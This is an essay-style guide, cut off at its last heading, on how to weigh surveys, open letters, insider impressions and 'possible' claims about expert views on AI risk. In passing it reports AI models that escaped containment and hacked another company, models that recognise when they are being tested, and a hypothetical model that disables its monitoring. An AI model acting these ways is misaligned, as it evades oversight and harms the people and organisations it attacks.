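Nearly all of this recruiting, however, looked for people connected with one subject. Researchers who had never thought about AI systems that improve themselves were unlikely to be included, and one PhD student in the study doubted that most AI researchers think about the problem at all. Of the 25 participants, 20 named automated AI research among the most severe risks. They may be right, and they know the subject better than their colleagues do, but people often choose a subject because they already think it matters, so their agreement doesn't show how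 common the view is among AI researchers in general.

The total also depends on the mix of employers. Eleven of the 25 worked or had worked at frontier companies, a far larger share than in the field as a whole. Staff at those companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. The study is good evidence that this division exists, since the interviewers spoke to people on both sides and recorded their explanations, but measuring how wide it is would take a much larger and more random sample.

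The same 25 conversations could also support very different headlines. In 16 of the transcripts, interviewees doubt on technical grounds that automation would lead to explosive growth. "Most experts interviewed doubt an intelligence explosion" would be nearly as defensible as "80% of experts interviewed see automated AI research as a top risk", and some of the same people would be in both groups. Field and colleagues make no claim about a consensus. They note that one person developed the categories for sorting the answers, and that nobody measured whether a second reader would have sorted them the same way.

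Palisade's interviewees had to appear on film, whereas Field and colleagues promised anonymity, which should have brought in people whose employers would dislike their answers. Off-the-record conversations encourage even more candour. Qureshi, introducing a podcast guest who has had many such conversations with researchers at AI labs, lists motives that range from optimism about humanity to the hope of building its "worthy successor", a hope few people would volunteer on camera.

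### Open letters

An open letter shows how many people signed, but not out of how many. *Pacing the Frontier*, the statement by laboratory employees, had 1,134 signatures on 28 July 2026. It had 1,324 by early August, according to Willison (2026), and later reached 1,386. Any letter gains names as more people hear about it and as organisers check signatures, so the increase doesn't show that alarm was growing.

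Such a count gives only the minimum number of people who agree. It can't support a claim about "most laboratory staff", because employees who disagreed had no way to record that. The organisers could have learned far more about opinion by sending the same text to everyone at one company and asking whether they agreed, disagreed or didn't know.

The meaning of the signatures also depends on the letter's wording. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the letter as asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. Someone who thinks a slowdown will probably never be necessary could sign that as a precaution, so it would be wrong to assume that every signatory wanted a slowdown in July 2026.

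Earlier letters show that who signs can depend heavily on what a letter asks for. Laboratory leaders and researchers such as Yann LeCun, who is sceptical of existential risk, agreed to the Asilomar Principles, a set of guidelines for AI development, according to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*. Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell supported the 2023 pause letter, but few leaders of AI companies did. Elon Musk was the best-known exception. The extinction statement published later that year asked for no restrictions, and company leaders such as Sam Altman signed it. A writer could portray the heads of AI companies as deeply worried or as indifferent, depending on which of these lists they chose.

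The risk of signing an open letter also affects what a signature shows. Just under a quarter of the people who had signed *Pacing the Frontier* by 28 July, 267 of 1,134, did so anonymously. About half the signatories withheld their names from another 2026 letter, in which Google and OpenAI employees backed Anthropic in its dispute with the US defense secretary, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in solidarity with Anthropic*. Supporting a competitor against the government probably felt riskier. *Pacing the Frontier* had senior executives among its signatories, and thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes a supportive statement from OpenAI. With management in favor, some employees may have signed a text they felt lukewarm about. A letter that employees sign against their company's wishes will usually have fewer signatures, but each will be better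 evidence of conviction.

### One alarmed expert and one dismissive one

Broadcasters who want to be fair often invite one guest from each side. This can create false balance, the impression that opinion divides evenly when it doesn't. The format would be the same whether 5% or 95% of researchers were alarmed, so the audience can't infer from it how common each view is.

Quoting one expert from each side can badly distort the balance of opinion. Only two of the 25 researchers in the Field interviews clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could achieve recursive self-improvement. The 25 aren't a representative sample of the field, but a debate between one of those two and one of the other 23 would have made even this small group look evenly split.

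Broadcast debates about the risk of extinction from AI usually leave out the middle of expert opinion. About a quarter of the ESPAI's 2024 respondents put the risk at 1% or less and another quarter put it at 25% or more, so a guest from each end would represent a sizeable group. But half of the respondents gave answers in between, and neither guest would speak for them. If a producer drew two respondents at random, the chance of getting one from each end would be only about one in eight.

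Pairing opponents works better for presenting arguments than for showing what experts as a whole think. Listeners can hear whether each guest can answer the other's best point, which they can't do when a story quotes three alarmed scientists in a row. A presenter could keep that advantage and avoid most of the harm by saying roughly what share of surveyed researchers hold each guest's view, and what the rest think.

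## Weigh personal impressions and unnamed sources against a survey

People who distrust a survey of researchers often rely instead on impressions from acquaintances who work in the field. In 2024 people on the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site, argued about whether such impressions can count against the ESPAI. One critic thought the 15% response rate in the 2023 round was too low for the results to show much about what AI researchers in general believe. The critic wrote that many of them "just don't seem too concerned" about the risks, and so considered non-response bias likely.

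Katja Grace, who leads the survey, asked where the critic got that view and why it was "a less biased source". The critic said it came from talking to two friends who are computer science professors. One of them, who had run surveys, had recently said that the ESPAI results didn't match the level of concern among friends and colleagues. The critic took this seriously because the professor was careful and sympathetic to worries about AI, and because the critic's own bias, if any, was towards believing the survey. But the critic conceded that other readers had too little information for the impression to be "at all worth updating on". Another commenter, who defended the survey, said their own impression of academic opinion broadly matched its results, but agreed that many AI researchers are extremely sceptical about the risk.

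The critic's objection to the response rate doesn't depend on the professors, and doubts about a survey deserve attention when they come from someone who would like it to be right. The concession was also right, because the critic knew how careful the professor was, while other readers knew only that a stranger trusted a friend. The same remark could reasonably persuade the critic without persuading them.

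Grace's question is still hard to answer because nobody recorded how many colleagues the professors had talked to, what those people had said, or whether anyone had asked them about extinction. If a survey is doubtful because 85% of the people invited didn't respond, a circle of friends is more doubtful, because it leaves out almost the whole field. When the other commenter reported a contrary impression, readers couldn't tell whose was closer to the truth.

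The professors' impression may not conflict with the survey. In the 2023 round, 53% of those who answered the general extinction question put the chance below 10%, so many of them didn't seem too concerned either. Conversation also reveals what people choose to bring up, while the ESPAI asks them for a probability, so a researcher who would answer "10%" on the survey might go for years without mentioning extinction to colleagues.

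### Why conversations mislead

Friends in a field tend to have trained in the same departments and to work on similar problems, and they may have become friends partly because they agree. A robotics professor and a safety researcher could each describe their acquaintances' views accurately and still reach opposite conclusions about what AI researchers think.

*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Steven Adler saying that "many researchers I know" believe Anthropic is "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Adler used to do safety research at OpenAI and co-founded an organisation that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies, so he probably knows unusually many researchers who worry about safety. He also compares companies without saying how large the danger is. A researcher who puts the total risk at 1% could agree with him if she thinks Anthropic is likely to build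 the most powerful systems.

People in the same circle also repeat each other. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), a *New York Times* report on the reaction to Jacob Coxon's resignation, draws on a dozen employees of AI companies. According to two of them, some workers joked that they had lost count of the private group chats about AI safety they belonged to. A member of five such chats may hear from the same frightened colleague in each and think that five colleagues are frightened. Newspaper readers can make the same mistake, because Isaac and Conger's *Doomsday conversations snowball at AI firms as workers urge caution* is the same report under another headline and adds no new sources.

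Striking remarks are easier to remember. Suppose you talk to 50 researchers, five of whom are alarmed, and later remember 80% of your conversations with the alarmed ones but only 20% of the others. You will remember four alarmed researchers and nine calm ones, so 31% of the researchers you remember will be alarmed, compared with 10% of those you met. If you find dismissive remarks more memorable, you will make the opposite error.

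What people say can also depend on who is listening. A researcher might dwell on her doubts with a friend known to worry about AI, but play them down with a colleague who finds the subject silly. The two listeners' accounts would then differ, even if both were truthful. The ESPAI also has problems with wording, but its organisers know what respondents were asked.

### How many opinions twenty colleagues are worth

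Statisticians have a standard way to allow for resemblance between the people in a sample. Score each researcher 1 if she is concerned about AI and 0 if she isn't, and let σ² be the variance of these scores, a measure of how much they differ from person to person. If n people have independent opinions, the variance of their average is σ²/n. If each pair of opinions has a correlation of ρ, it rises to

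σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

To find how many independent opinions would give an equally precise average, set this equal to σ²/m and solve for m:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

A correlation of 0 means that two colleagues are no more likely to agree than two strangers from the field, and a correlation of 1 means that they always agree. At 0.3, in a field where half the researchers are concerned, two colleagues will agree 65% of the time, compared with 50% for strangers. That doesn't sound like a very close-knit group, but twenty such colleagues count as

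20 / (1 + 19 × 0.3) = 3.0

independent opinions. Nobody seems to have measured ρ for researchers' views on AI risk, so 0.3 is only an illustration. With a correlation of 0.1 the twenty would count as about seven opinions, and with 0.5 as about two.

Meeting more people from the same circle soon adds little. As n grows, m approaches 1/ρ, which is 3.3 when ρ is 0.3, so talking to 200 colleagues is hardly more informative than talking to 20. Talking to people in a second, unrelated circle helps much more. If each of the critic's two professors had talked to 30 colleagues, and the two groups were unrelated, the professors' impressions together would be worth about six independent opinions.

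Even that is generous, because the formula assumes that a circle is as likely to lean one way as the other. If yours consists mainly of safety researchers, you should expect it to overstate the field's concern, and no value of m will correct for that. The formula also assumes that you know what each of the twenty thinks, but most people who describe the mood of their department have asked only a few colleagues and guessed the rest.

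### Combining an impression with a survey

A reader who has both a survey and an impression can use both. The numbers in the following example are assumed for illustration.

Suppose a survey finds that 50% of researchers are concerned. You give that figure a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, so you think the true share is probably between 42% and 58%. For a survey with as many answers as the ESPAI, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of little more than one point. The rest allows for other errors, especially non-response bias.

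If you describe your uncertainty about a share p by a beta distribution, the usual curve for an unknown proportion, a standard deviation of s makes the survey worth

p(1 − p)/s² − 1

independent observations. Here that is 0.25/0.0064 − 1, or about 38, however many people answered.

Now suppose that four of your twenty colleagues, or 20%, are concerned. Because they count as only three opinions, the combined estimate is

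(38 × 50% + 3 × 20%) / 41 = 48%.

Conversations with twenty people have moved the estimate by two points. Even if none of them had been concerned, it would have fallen only to 46%.

An old survey should get less weight as a guide to present opinion. If it predates an important event, you might raise its standard deviation to 15 points, which makes it worth about ten observations. The same twenty colleagues then bring the estimate down to 43%. The table also shows the estimate you get if you ignore the colleagues' resemblance to each other and count them as twenty independent opinions.

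| Standard deviation of the survey | Worth in observations | Estimate if the colleagues count as 3 | Estimate if they count as 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 38 | 48% | 40% |
| 15 points | 10 | 43% | 30% |

How you count your colleagues matters more here than how old the survey is. If you treat twenty friends as twenty independent sources, you can persuade yourself that a survey is badly wrong when your evidence barely counts against it.

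Three independent opinions should have as much weight as the survey only if the survey is worth just three observations. The survey's estimate would then have a standard deviation of 25 points, close to the 29 points you would have if you knew nothing and thought every share from 0% to 100% equally likely. So a general impression of how common an opinion is should outweigh a survey only if the survey provides almost no information.

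This would have been a fair way to settle the argument on the forum. Even if the two professors had heard no concern from any of their 60 colleagues, counting those colleagues as six opinions would lower a survey share of 50%, with the smaller uncertainty, only to about 43%. The critic could reasonably have lowered the survey's figures somewhat because of the professors' impression, but not dismissed them.

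### What insiders can add

The calculation so far treats a conversation as a survey with a small, unrepresentative sample. But people inside AI companies may also know things that a survey of conference authors can't reveal.

An employee may have seen an unpublished result, and one reliable witness can be enough to establish it, regardless of how many other people share that witness's opinion. Coxon told Axios that models know when researchers are testing them, and that this is "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". He was describing something he had seen at work, which other staff could confirm or deny. His testimony is therefore more useful as evidence of how the models behave than as evidence of how many of his colleagues are frightened.

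Insiders can also notice a change that came after the latest survey. The most recent ESPAI answers are from December 2024. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped containment and hacked another company, and nine of the employees in The Irish Times described meetings held afterwards, at which many attendees agreed that AI companies were building the technology too fast. In the same report Roy Bahat, head of the investment firm Bloomberg Beta, says that sober researchers who had prided themselves on being even-handed "are now sounding terrified".

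Bahat doesn't say how many researchers he means, but an observer can be better at judging whether worry has grown than how common it is. Suppose the share of worried people has always been 20 points higher among his acquaintances than in the field. If that share rises by 30 points among his acquaintances, the field may well have become more worried too, since the same bias affects both the earlier and later figures. The comparison fails if he has made new acquaintances, or if the old ones have just become more willing to talk. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that lobbies for AI regulation, tells the newspaper that people had kept quiet for fear of seeming too alarmist and that there is now "a bit of a dam break". If Leahy is right, some of the researchers who seem newly terrified to Bahat were already terrified but hadn't told him.

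People can be more candid in private conversation than in an interview or even a confidential questionnaire. The report quotes messages from a group chat among Anthropic workers. "It's what we've all been saying," one employee wrote of Coxon's warning. "It's just public-facing now." Isaac and Conger add that the newspaper had seen the chat, a detail missing from the Irish version. The messages are better evidence than a source's memory of them would be, and the employees were writing to colleagues rather than reporters. Still, "we" presumably means the people in the chat, or the ones the writer talks to. Employees who disagree with Coxon may have said so in a different chat.

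Finally, a conversation can reveal reasons that a survey percentage omits. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, summarises Coxon's argument that researchers can see the hazards but carry on because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop. If this is right, AI development can be rapid even when fear is widespread, and staff who keep working on it aren't necessarily calm. Readers can judge this argument without knowing how many of his colleagues accept it.

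### Coxon's report of private fear

Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* quotes Coxon as writing, about executives and senior researchers who sound measured in the press, "I hear the same people express fear privately". He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, so he was in a position to know something about this, and he told NBC and CNN what he had heard there. Infobae's *Podría pasar el año que viene* (2026) reports him saying that people on Anthropic's internal messaging system weren't panicking about present AI but were afraid of what the world would be like in two years. He was most struck by engineers who, while working on code, soberly discussed whether the next year's AI could produce a virus that kills everyone. Infobae's *Jacob Coxon, el ingeniero que renunció a Anthropic, volvió a advertir* (2026) reports that he told the BBC some employees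 were thinking of buying land in case of instability.

He had seen only part of the two companies, though. Axios reports that he had been at Anthropic for only four months, and the company had more than 5,000 employees by the time it listed on the stock market in November. Ghaffary's *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* calls him a "rank-and-file staffer", who would normally hear less from executives than their deputies do. He had spent most of the three years at OpenAI, where, by his own account in International Business Times, many people "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". That qualification makes his report more believable, but it is hard to reconcile with his broader statement that "the people building AI" believe it could kill everyone by 2030. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press story, sensibly attributes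 this belief to "some" of them.

Ghaffary reports that people have often dismissed dire predictions by technology leaders as attempts to advertise their products' power, to present themselves as the best stewards of it, or to bring about regulation that suits them. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public when Coxon resigned, but he left Anthropic two months before any of his equity there would have vested. He still owns equity in OpenAI, so he has some financial interest. However, accusing the company of gambling with people's lives and suggesting a temporary ban on making AI more capable would be an unlikely way to raise its value.

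People can have motives other than money. Nolan reports that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people and that in November he spoke to protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters. Someone who wants AI development to slow down has a reason to make his former colleagues sound as frightened as possible. That motive is no reason to think Coxon made anything up, but it may have affected which conversations he mentioned.

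If only 5% of Anthropic's staff feared extinction, that would still be 250 people, easily enough for one to resign with a warning and several others to support him. By the day after the resignation, two current employees had publicly agreed with him, and Ghaffary describes a wave of support from staff at various AI companies. All of this could have happened whether 5% or 50% were afraid, so it hardly helps us tell which share is closer to the truth.

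The support for Coxon does make it less likely that he was entirely wrong about his colleagues. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He estimated the chance at more than 10% within a decade, and added that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to get one. A marketing department is unlikely to have suggested that admission. According to Infobae, Anthropic replied publicly that it had always been open about "unprecedented risks" as well as benefits, which doesn't contradict Coxon.

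Parts of his report can be checked. The messages seen by the *New York Times* confirm that some employees had been saying similar things among themselves, and Hubinger published his estimate under his own name. Scripps News' *'Gambling with our lives'* reports that he put the chance at under 10%, the reverse of what he wrote. Anyone can correct that by reading his post, but if he had made the remark at dinner, the error might never have been corrected.

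The claim that executives are more frightened than they admit is harder to check, and some of them already express serious concern in public. Ghaffary notes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has publicly given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", and that Elon Musk has put the chance of AI destroying humanity as high as 20%. Coxon's report is more informative about executives who sound calmer than these two, but he doesn't name them. His former colleague Samuel Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". An outside organisation could test this with an anonymous survey of Anthropic's staff, asking their seniority, their estimate of the risk, and whether they would state it publicly.

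Coxon's report is good evidence that staff at Anthropic seriously discuss the possibility of extinction and that at least some of them fear it. It is weaker evidence about whether AI will kill everyone than his access might suggest. He told NBC that present models don't pose a significant risk and that he was extrapolating a year ahead. On CNN he started from the July hacking incident, which was public, and imagined more capable systems acting with the same independence. An insider may be better at judging how fast the systems are improving, but outsiders can assess the argument that this improvement will lead to extinction just as well.

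### What insiders told two columnists in 2025

In March 2025 Ezra Klein and Kevin Roose each argued in the *New York Times* that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might be very close, relying partly on what insiders had told them. Klein wrote that one person after another from AI laboratories and government had told him so. They had once expected it to take five to fifteen years, and now expected two or three. Roose wrote that the people closest to the technology tended to be the most worried about how fast it was advancing. He predicted that one or more companies would claim to have built AGI, probably in 2026 or 2027.

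Laboratory staff could see models that the public couldn't, so they were well placed to know how quickly the next generation was improving. The officials mostly depended on the laboratories for technical information, so agreement between the two groups was weaker confirmation than it seemed. Neither columnist gave a count, and readers couldn't tell how many of the insiders they had spoken to disagreed.

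Many of the sources had something to gain. Companies were raising money on the promise of AGI, and officials who have worked on a subject like others to treat it as urgent. Roose raised the problem of hype himself, and answered that independent experts, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, were saying similar things. That is a reasonable reply to the charge that everyone had something to gain, but Hinton and Bengio are among the experts reporters quote most, so their agreement is little evidence of how many others shared the view.

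Even if AGI had been decades away, Klein would probably have heard that it was near, because people who expect it soon are more likely to join these companies and to seek out a columnist. His columns were therefore much better evidence that many insiders expected AGI soon than that it would arrive soon.

The change in his sources' expectations is the most informative part of Klein's account. At the time, the latest published ESPAI date for HLMI was 2047. Researchers had already moved it up to 2042 in their answers to the next round, but those results were unpublished. Klein had heard about a shift in the same direction a year and a half before the survey's readers could see it. The shift he reported was much larger, but his sources were different people predicting a different event. They meant AI that could do nearly anything a person can do at a computer, while HLMI also includes physical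 work.

Both columns contain claims that time can test, unlike most reports of insider opinion. Ghaffary reports that by September 2026 executives at OpenAI and Nvidia were heralding a new "AGI era", so Roose's prediction has at least come close. But he was predicting what companies would claim, and company staff have some control over that. Klein's sources expected to wait two or three years, a period that will not be over until March 2028.

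### When an impression should outweigh a survey

If the question is how common an opinion is among AI researchers in general, a personal impression should usually move an estimate at most a few percentage points from the result of a decent survey. The impression should carry more weight than the survey in three situations.

A personal impression can outweigh a survey when the claim is about people the survey hardly reached. Someone who has worked for years on several teams at a frontier lab knows more about opinion there than a reader of the ESPAI, which largely misses such staff. But her impression is evidence only about the people she has dealt with, and she should say who they were.

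Another case is when something important has happened since the survey, and the observer can compare what the same acquaintances said before and after. The events of summer 2026 probably qualify. Even then, the observer's evidence mainly shows the direction of the change, and the old survey may still be the best starting point for estimating its size.

The third case is when the insider reports a fact rather than how common an opinion is. If an engineer says that a model disabled its monitoring during a test, a survey in which 90% of outside researchers thought this unlikely would be poor evidence against her. A reader should ask whether she saw the test herself, what she gains by describing it, and whether anyone else can produce the logs.

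People with access can also replace an impression with a small survey, with little effort. An employee who wants to know what her colleagues think could draw twenty names at random from the staff list, send each person the same written question, and report how many answered and how many refused. If all twenty answered, they would count as nearly twenty independent opinions about that company, instead of the three she gets from her friends.

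## Judge the claim that experts consider something possible

A possibility claim is a statement that experts think something could happen, or that they can't rule it out, with no probability attached. Such claims are hard to dispute because almost anything is possible in some sense. A reader can still ask which sense the speaker meant, and whether it is strong enough to support the conclusion drawn from it.

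### Four meanings of one sentence

In its weakest sense, the sentence "It is possible that an AI system will black out a whole country by 2030" means only that such a blackout can be described without contradiction. The same is true of a blackout caused by a pocket calculator, so a speaker who means no more than this has told us nothing about AI.

The speaker may mean that the blackout is consistent with known physics. That standard rules out an AI that sends its commands faster than light, but little else. It even allows every computer in the world to run without a fault until 2030.

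In conversation, "possible" more often means that nothing the speaker knows excludes the event, so whether the claim is true depends on who makes it. Someone who knows nothing about electricity can truthfully call the event possible, while an engineer who knows that operators run the whole grid by hand, without computers, cannot. The less people know, the more they can truthfully call possible, including things that are contradictory. A person who hasn't tried dividing 8,633 can truthfully say that it may be a prime number, though it is 89 × 97. When someone says that she can't exclude an event, this is informative only if she tried to exclude it and knew enough to succeed if it were impossible.

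A grid operator who calls a blackout "possible" might instead mean that it is likely enough to plan for. Preparing is worth the money when the probability of a blackout is higher than the cost of preparing divided by the loss it would prevent. That threshold is 0.1% for a backup system that costs $10 million and would prevent $10 billion in losses, but 10% for a factory owner whose $100,000 generator would save $1 million. The operator and the factory owner could agree that the probability is 1% and still disagree about whether a blackout is "possible" in this sense.

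The meaning of "possible" can shift from weak to strong without anybody lying. A reporter asks an expert whether any law of physics prevents AI from blacking out the country, and she says no. The headline becomes "AI could black out the country, expert says", and a reader concludes that a blackout is likely enough to prepare for.

### Some expert, many experts, the typical expert

The word "experts" is as vague as "possible". "Experts think AI could cause human extinction" is true even if only two of them think so. A claim about "many experts" requires a count and the size of the field, and a claim about the typical expert requires something like a median from a decent survey.

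Writers can also gain supporters for a claim by weakening it. In the 2022 ESPAI, 48% of respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 10% chance, and 75% gave them a chance above zero. AI Impacts wouldn't be surprised if many answers of 0% and 1% stood for tiny fractions of a percent. If so, "nearly all AI researchers consider an extremely bad outcome possible" and "fewer than half give it even a 10% chance" could both describe the same answers. The first sounds like a consensus, but it includes people who think the danger is negligible.

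### How people read "possible", "may" and "cannot rule out"

In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Sherman Kent recalls a 1951 US intelligence estimate that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. This jolted the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked his colleagues on the board that had approved the sentence, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

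Kent concluded that analysts should use "possible" only for important events whose odds they couldn't estimate, and never with an adjective such as "serious" or "distinct". When they could estimate the odds, they should choose from a short list of terms. "Probable" would mean 75%, give or take about 12 points, and "almost certainly not" would mean 7%, give or take about 5. But he admitted that many people use "possible" for anything with a chance below 40%, 30% or 20%. Some colleagues, whom he called the "poets", thought he was giving language a bogus precision, and he gave up hope of printing his chart in every estimate.

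In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, David Wark tested expressions such as "probably" and "possibly" on 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers. They gave each expression a probability from 0% to 100%, in steps of ten, or marked the question as not applicable. Wark counted a consensus when at least 70% of the answers fell within ten points of the most common one. "Probably" reached that threshold with 90% of analysts, and "may" just reached it with 73%. "Possibly", "might" and "could" fell short, although the most common answer for each was 50%. Only 53% of analysts placed "possibly" between 40% and 60%.

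The popularity of 50% is probably misleading. When a respondent marked several adjacent figures, Wark recorded the average, so an analyst who thought "possible" covered 10% to 90% would have been recorded as answering 50%. The results therefore don't distinguish people who took the word to mean an even chance from people who thought it implied no particular probability.

A much later study found similar disagreement among professionals who use the word in public warnings. European avalanche services describe triggering an avalanche as "possible" or "likely". Ebert, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, asked users of Scotland's forecasts to put numbers on these terms. The average for "triggering is possible" was 35%, with a very wide spread. They also asked the country's 24 professional forecasters how many slopes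 out of 100 would avalanche if triggering was "possible". The 19 valid answers ranged from 2 to 50 and averaged 23. Users who were asked this question averaged 28, fairly close to the forecasters' average, but two forecasters could still mean very different things by the same warning.

Both groups may have been thinking of chances far higher than the real ones. Ebert and colleagues cite an estimate that even at the "considerable" danger level, someone who takes no precautions has at most about a 1% chance of triggering an avalanche on a fresh slope. They also suggest some forecasters would regard a 10% chance of an avalanche as high, and so wouldn't call it "unlikely". AI researchers may likewise call extinction "a real possibility" when they would call a harmless event with the same odds "very unlikely".

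People also use "possible" for events less likely than the probability they give when asked what the word means. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (Teigen, 2022) reviews experiments that told people a type of battery lasts between 1.5 and 3.5 hours. When asked how long a battery "can" last, or which duration is "possible", people tended to pick 3.5 hours, even if only 5–10% of the batteries lasted that long. Yet in some studies that asked directly for a number, people put "entirely possible" at around 50%. So when an expert says what AI "could" do, she may mean the most extreme outcome she takes seriously, while her listeners hear something close to an even chance.

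Teigen, citing earlier work on intelligence analysis, lists "it cannot be ruled out" among expressions too vague to be useful.

The choice of words can change decisions even when the probability stays the same. In another experiment that Teigen describes, people advised a patient on a controversial treatment for migraine. Nearly everyone recommended it when told there was "some possibility" it would help, but only a third did when told this was "quite uncertain". People take both phrases to mean a chance of about 30–35%. Of those given only a number, 58% recommended the treatment. "Possible" draws attention to reasons why something might happen, and "uncertain" to reasons why it might not. A journalist reporting an expert's 30% estimate of a risk can therefore alarm readers by calling it "possible" or calm them by calling it "uncertain", without misreporting the expert.

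Several literature reviews suggest that individuals use words like "possible" fairly consistently, according to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, though other studies dispute this. If the reviews are right, someone who follows one scientist for years can learn what she means by "possible". That doesn't help with a claim that unnamed experts consider something possible, because each of them may mean something different.

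### The IPCC's scale

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has tried to solve the problem by giving words fixed meanings. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, set out this scale:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
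| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The scale lets readers test authors' claims against later evidence. If half of the events they called "very likely" didn't happen, they would have been wrong, but the same result wouldn't prove them wrong if they had only called those events "possible". However, the scale's ranges overlap, so a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely".

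Readers also don't absorb the definitions. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, showed 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report, which used a nearly identical scale. The volunteers gave a best estimate of the probability the IPCC meant, and the lowest and highest values it could have. For "very likely", only 3% of those who saw no definitions gave a range entirely within the official one. Among those who could open the table of definitions at any time, 6% did.

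Readers mostly erred towards the middle of the scale, taking high probabilities to be lower than meant and low ones to be higher. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) found the same tendency in samples from 24 countries, using 17 languages. An AI researcher who calls a disaster "very unlikely" may therefore alarm people more than she intends.

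Printing the numbers beside the words, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", brought readers closer to the intended meaning in every sample. Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, recommends doing this every time and moving the boundaries between terms closer to ordinary usage. When the boundaries were based on how Americans ordinarily use the words, about 40% of British and Australian readers' estimates matched the definitions, compared with 26% under the IPCC's boundaries. Because most estimates still didn't match, it is safer to rely on the number than on the word.

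Other organisations use different scales. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, report that US intelligence guidelines define "very unlikely" as 5–20%, so an event with a 15% chance is "very unlikely" under those guidelines but not on the IPCC's scale. *Confident, likely, or both*, an analysis of three later IPCC reports, notes criticism that authors applied the IPCC's wording rules inconsistently. The IPCC's scale also doesn't define "possible", "may" or "could". Teigen points out that IPCC authors still use "can" and "could" repeatedly, so even a carefully edited report can contain claims of possibility that its own definitions don't cover.

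### What a possibility claim should specify

A possibility claim becomes useful evidence about the future as its author fills in what "possible" leaves out:

- who holds the view, and whether they know enough to have ruled the event out
- how many hold it, out of how many who were asked
- what probability they give it, even if only a range
- by when it would happen
- under what conditions, such as no new regulation
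- for what reason, preferably as a series of steps that other people can check

The period a forecast covers is easy to overlook. A steady risk of about 1% a year adds up to 10% over ten years and 65% over a hundred. Three people with the same view could give three different figures because they have different periods in mind, and a person who gives no period could mean any of them.

#### Hinton's 10%

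Geoffrey Hinton's remark of September 2026 meets this standard better than most. He named the event (AI kills all humans), the period (a decade) and a number (10%). But he called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate", which is weaker than calling it his own estimate, since someone could say the same of 3% and 30%. According to International Business Times, Hinton has also told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

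Hinton also argued that people have never before created beings that may soon be smarter than they are, and that such systems could design viruses, carry out devastating cyberattacks, or cause chaos just by talking to people. He added that AI had countless other ways to get rid of us "if it wanted to". His examples explain how an AI might kill people, but they don't show how likely it is to want to, which is the more disputed step, so they would support 1% about as well as 10%. He also didn't say whether his figure assumes that governments do nothing to reduce the danger.

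The remark is strong evidence that one of the field's most distinguished scientists takes extinction within a decade seriously, but weak evidence that the chance is one in ten. It is no evidence of what the typical researcher thinks.

#### Reich's distinction

In November 2026 Rob Reich, a political philosopher at Stanford, considered human extinction from AI implausible but an AI catastrophe imaginable. The distinction is useful because people often conflate the two. International Business Times, for example, describes Hinton's 10% and the 10–25% given by Dario Amodei of Anthropic as "different numbers on the same claim", though Hinton was talking about the death of all humans and Amodei about a catastrophe for civilisation.

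Reich's two adjectives measure different things, however. "Implausible" is a judgement about likelihood, while "imaginable", taken literally, is close to the weakest sense of "possible". People can imagine implausible things, including extinction. He presumably meant that catastrophe is the more realistic danger, and this must be right, since extinction would itself be a catastrophe and so can't be more probable. But the distinction fits both someone who gives extinction a 0.1% chance and catastrophe 1%, and someone who gives them 2% and 40%. The second person should want much stronger action. Quoting only half of the distinction would also make Reich seem like an optimist or a pessimist, depending on the half.

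#### OpenAI's "cannot rule out"

In August 2026 OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model Astra had Critical cyber capability, the highest level in the company's safety framework. The statement gave no probability, but it concerned an existing system, so further testing could settle the question. OpenAI could also study Astra more closely than anyone else.

That access makes the statement informative. If the company's tests would rule out Critical capability in 80% of models that lack it, and never in a model that has it, then a failure to rule it out is five times as probable if the model has the capability as if it doesn't. Someone who had given Astra a 10% chance of being Critical should raise that to 36%. The same statement from a commentator who had never tested the model would have a likelihood ratio of 1, so it shouldn't change the estimate.

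OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls, and on 1 September it classified the model as Critical. A careful company should say it "cannot rule out" that level for many models that turn out to fall below it, because the point of the warning is to tighten controls before anyone knows the answer. So this case doesn't show that "cannot rule out" usually means "probably".

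### What possibility can justify

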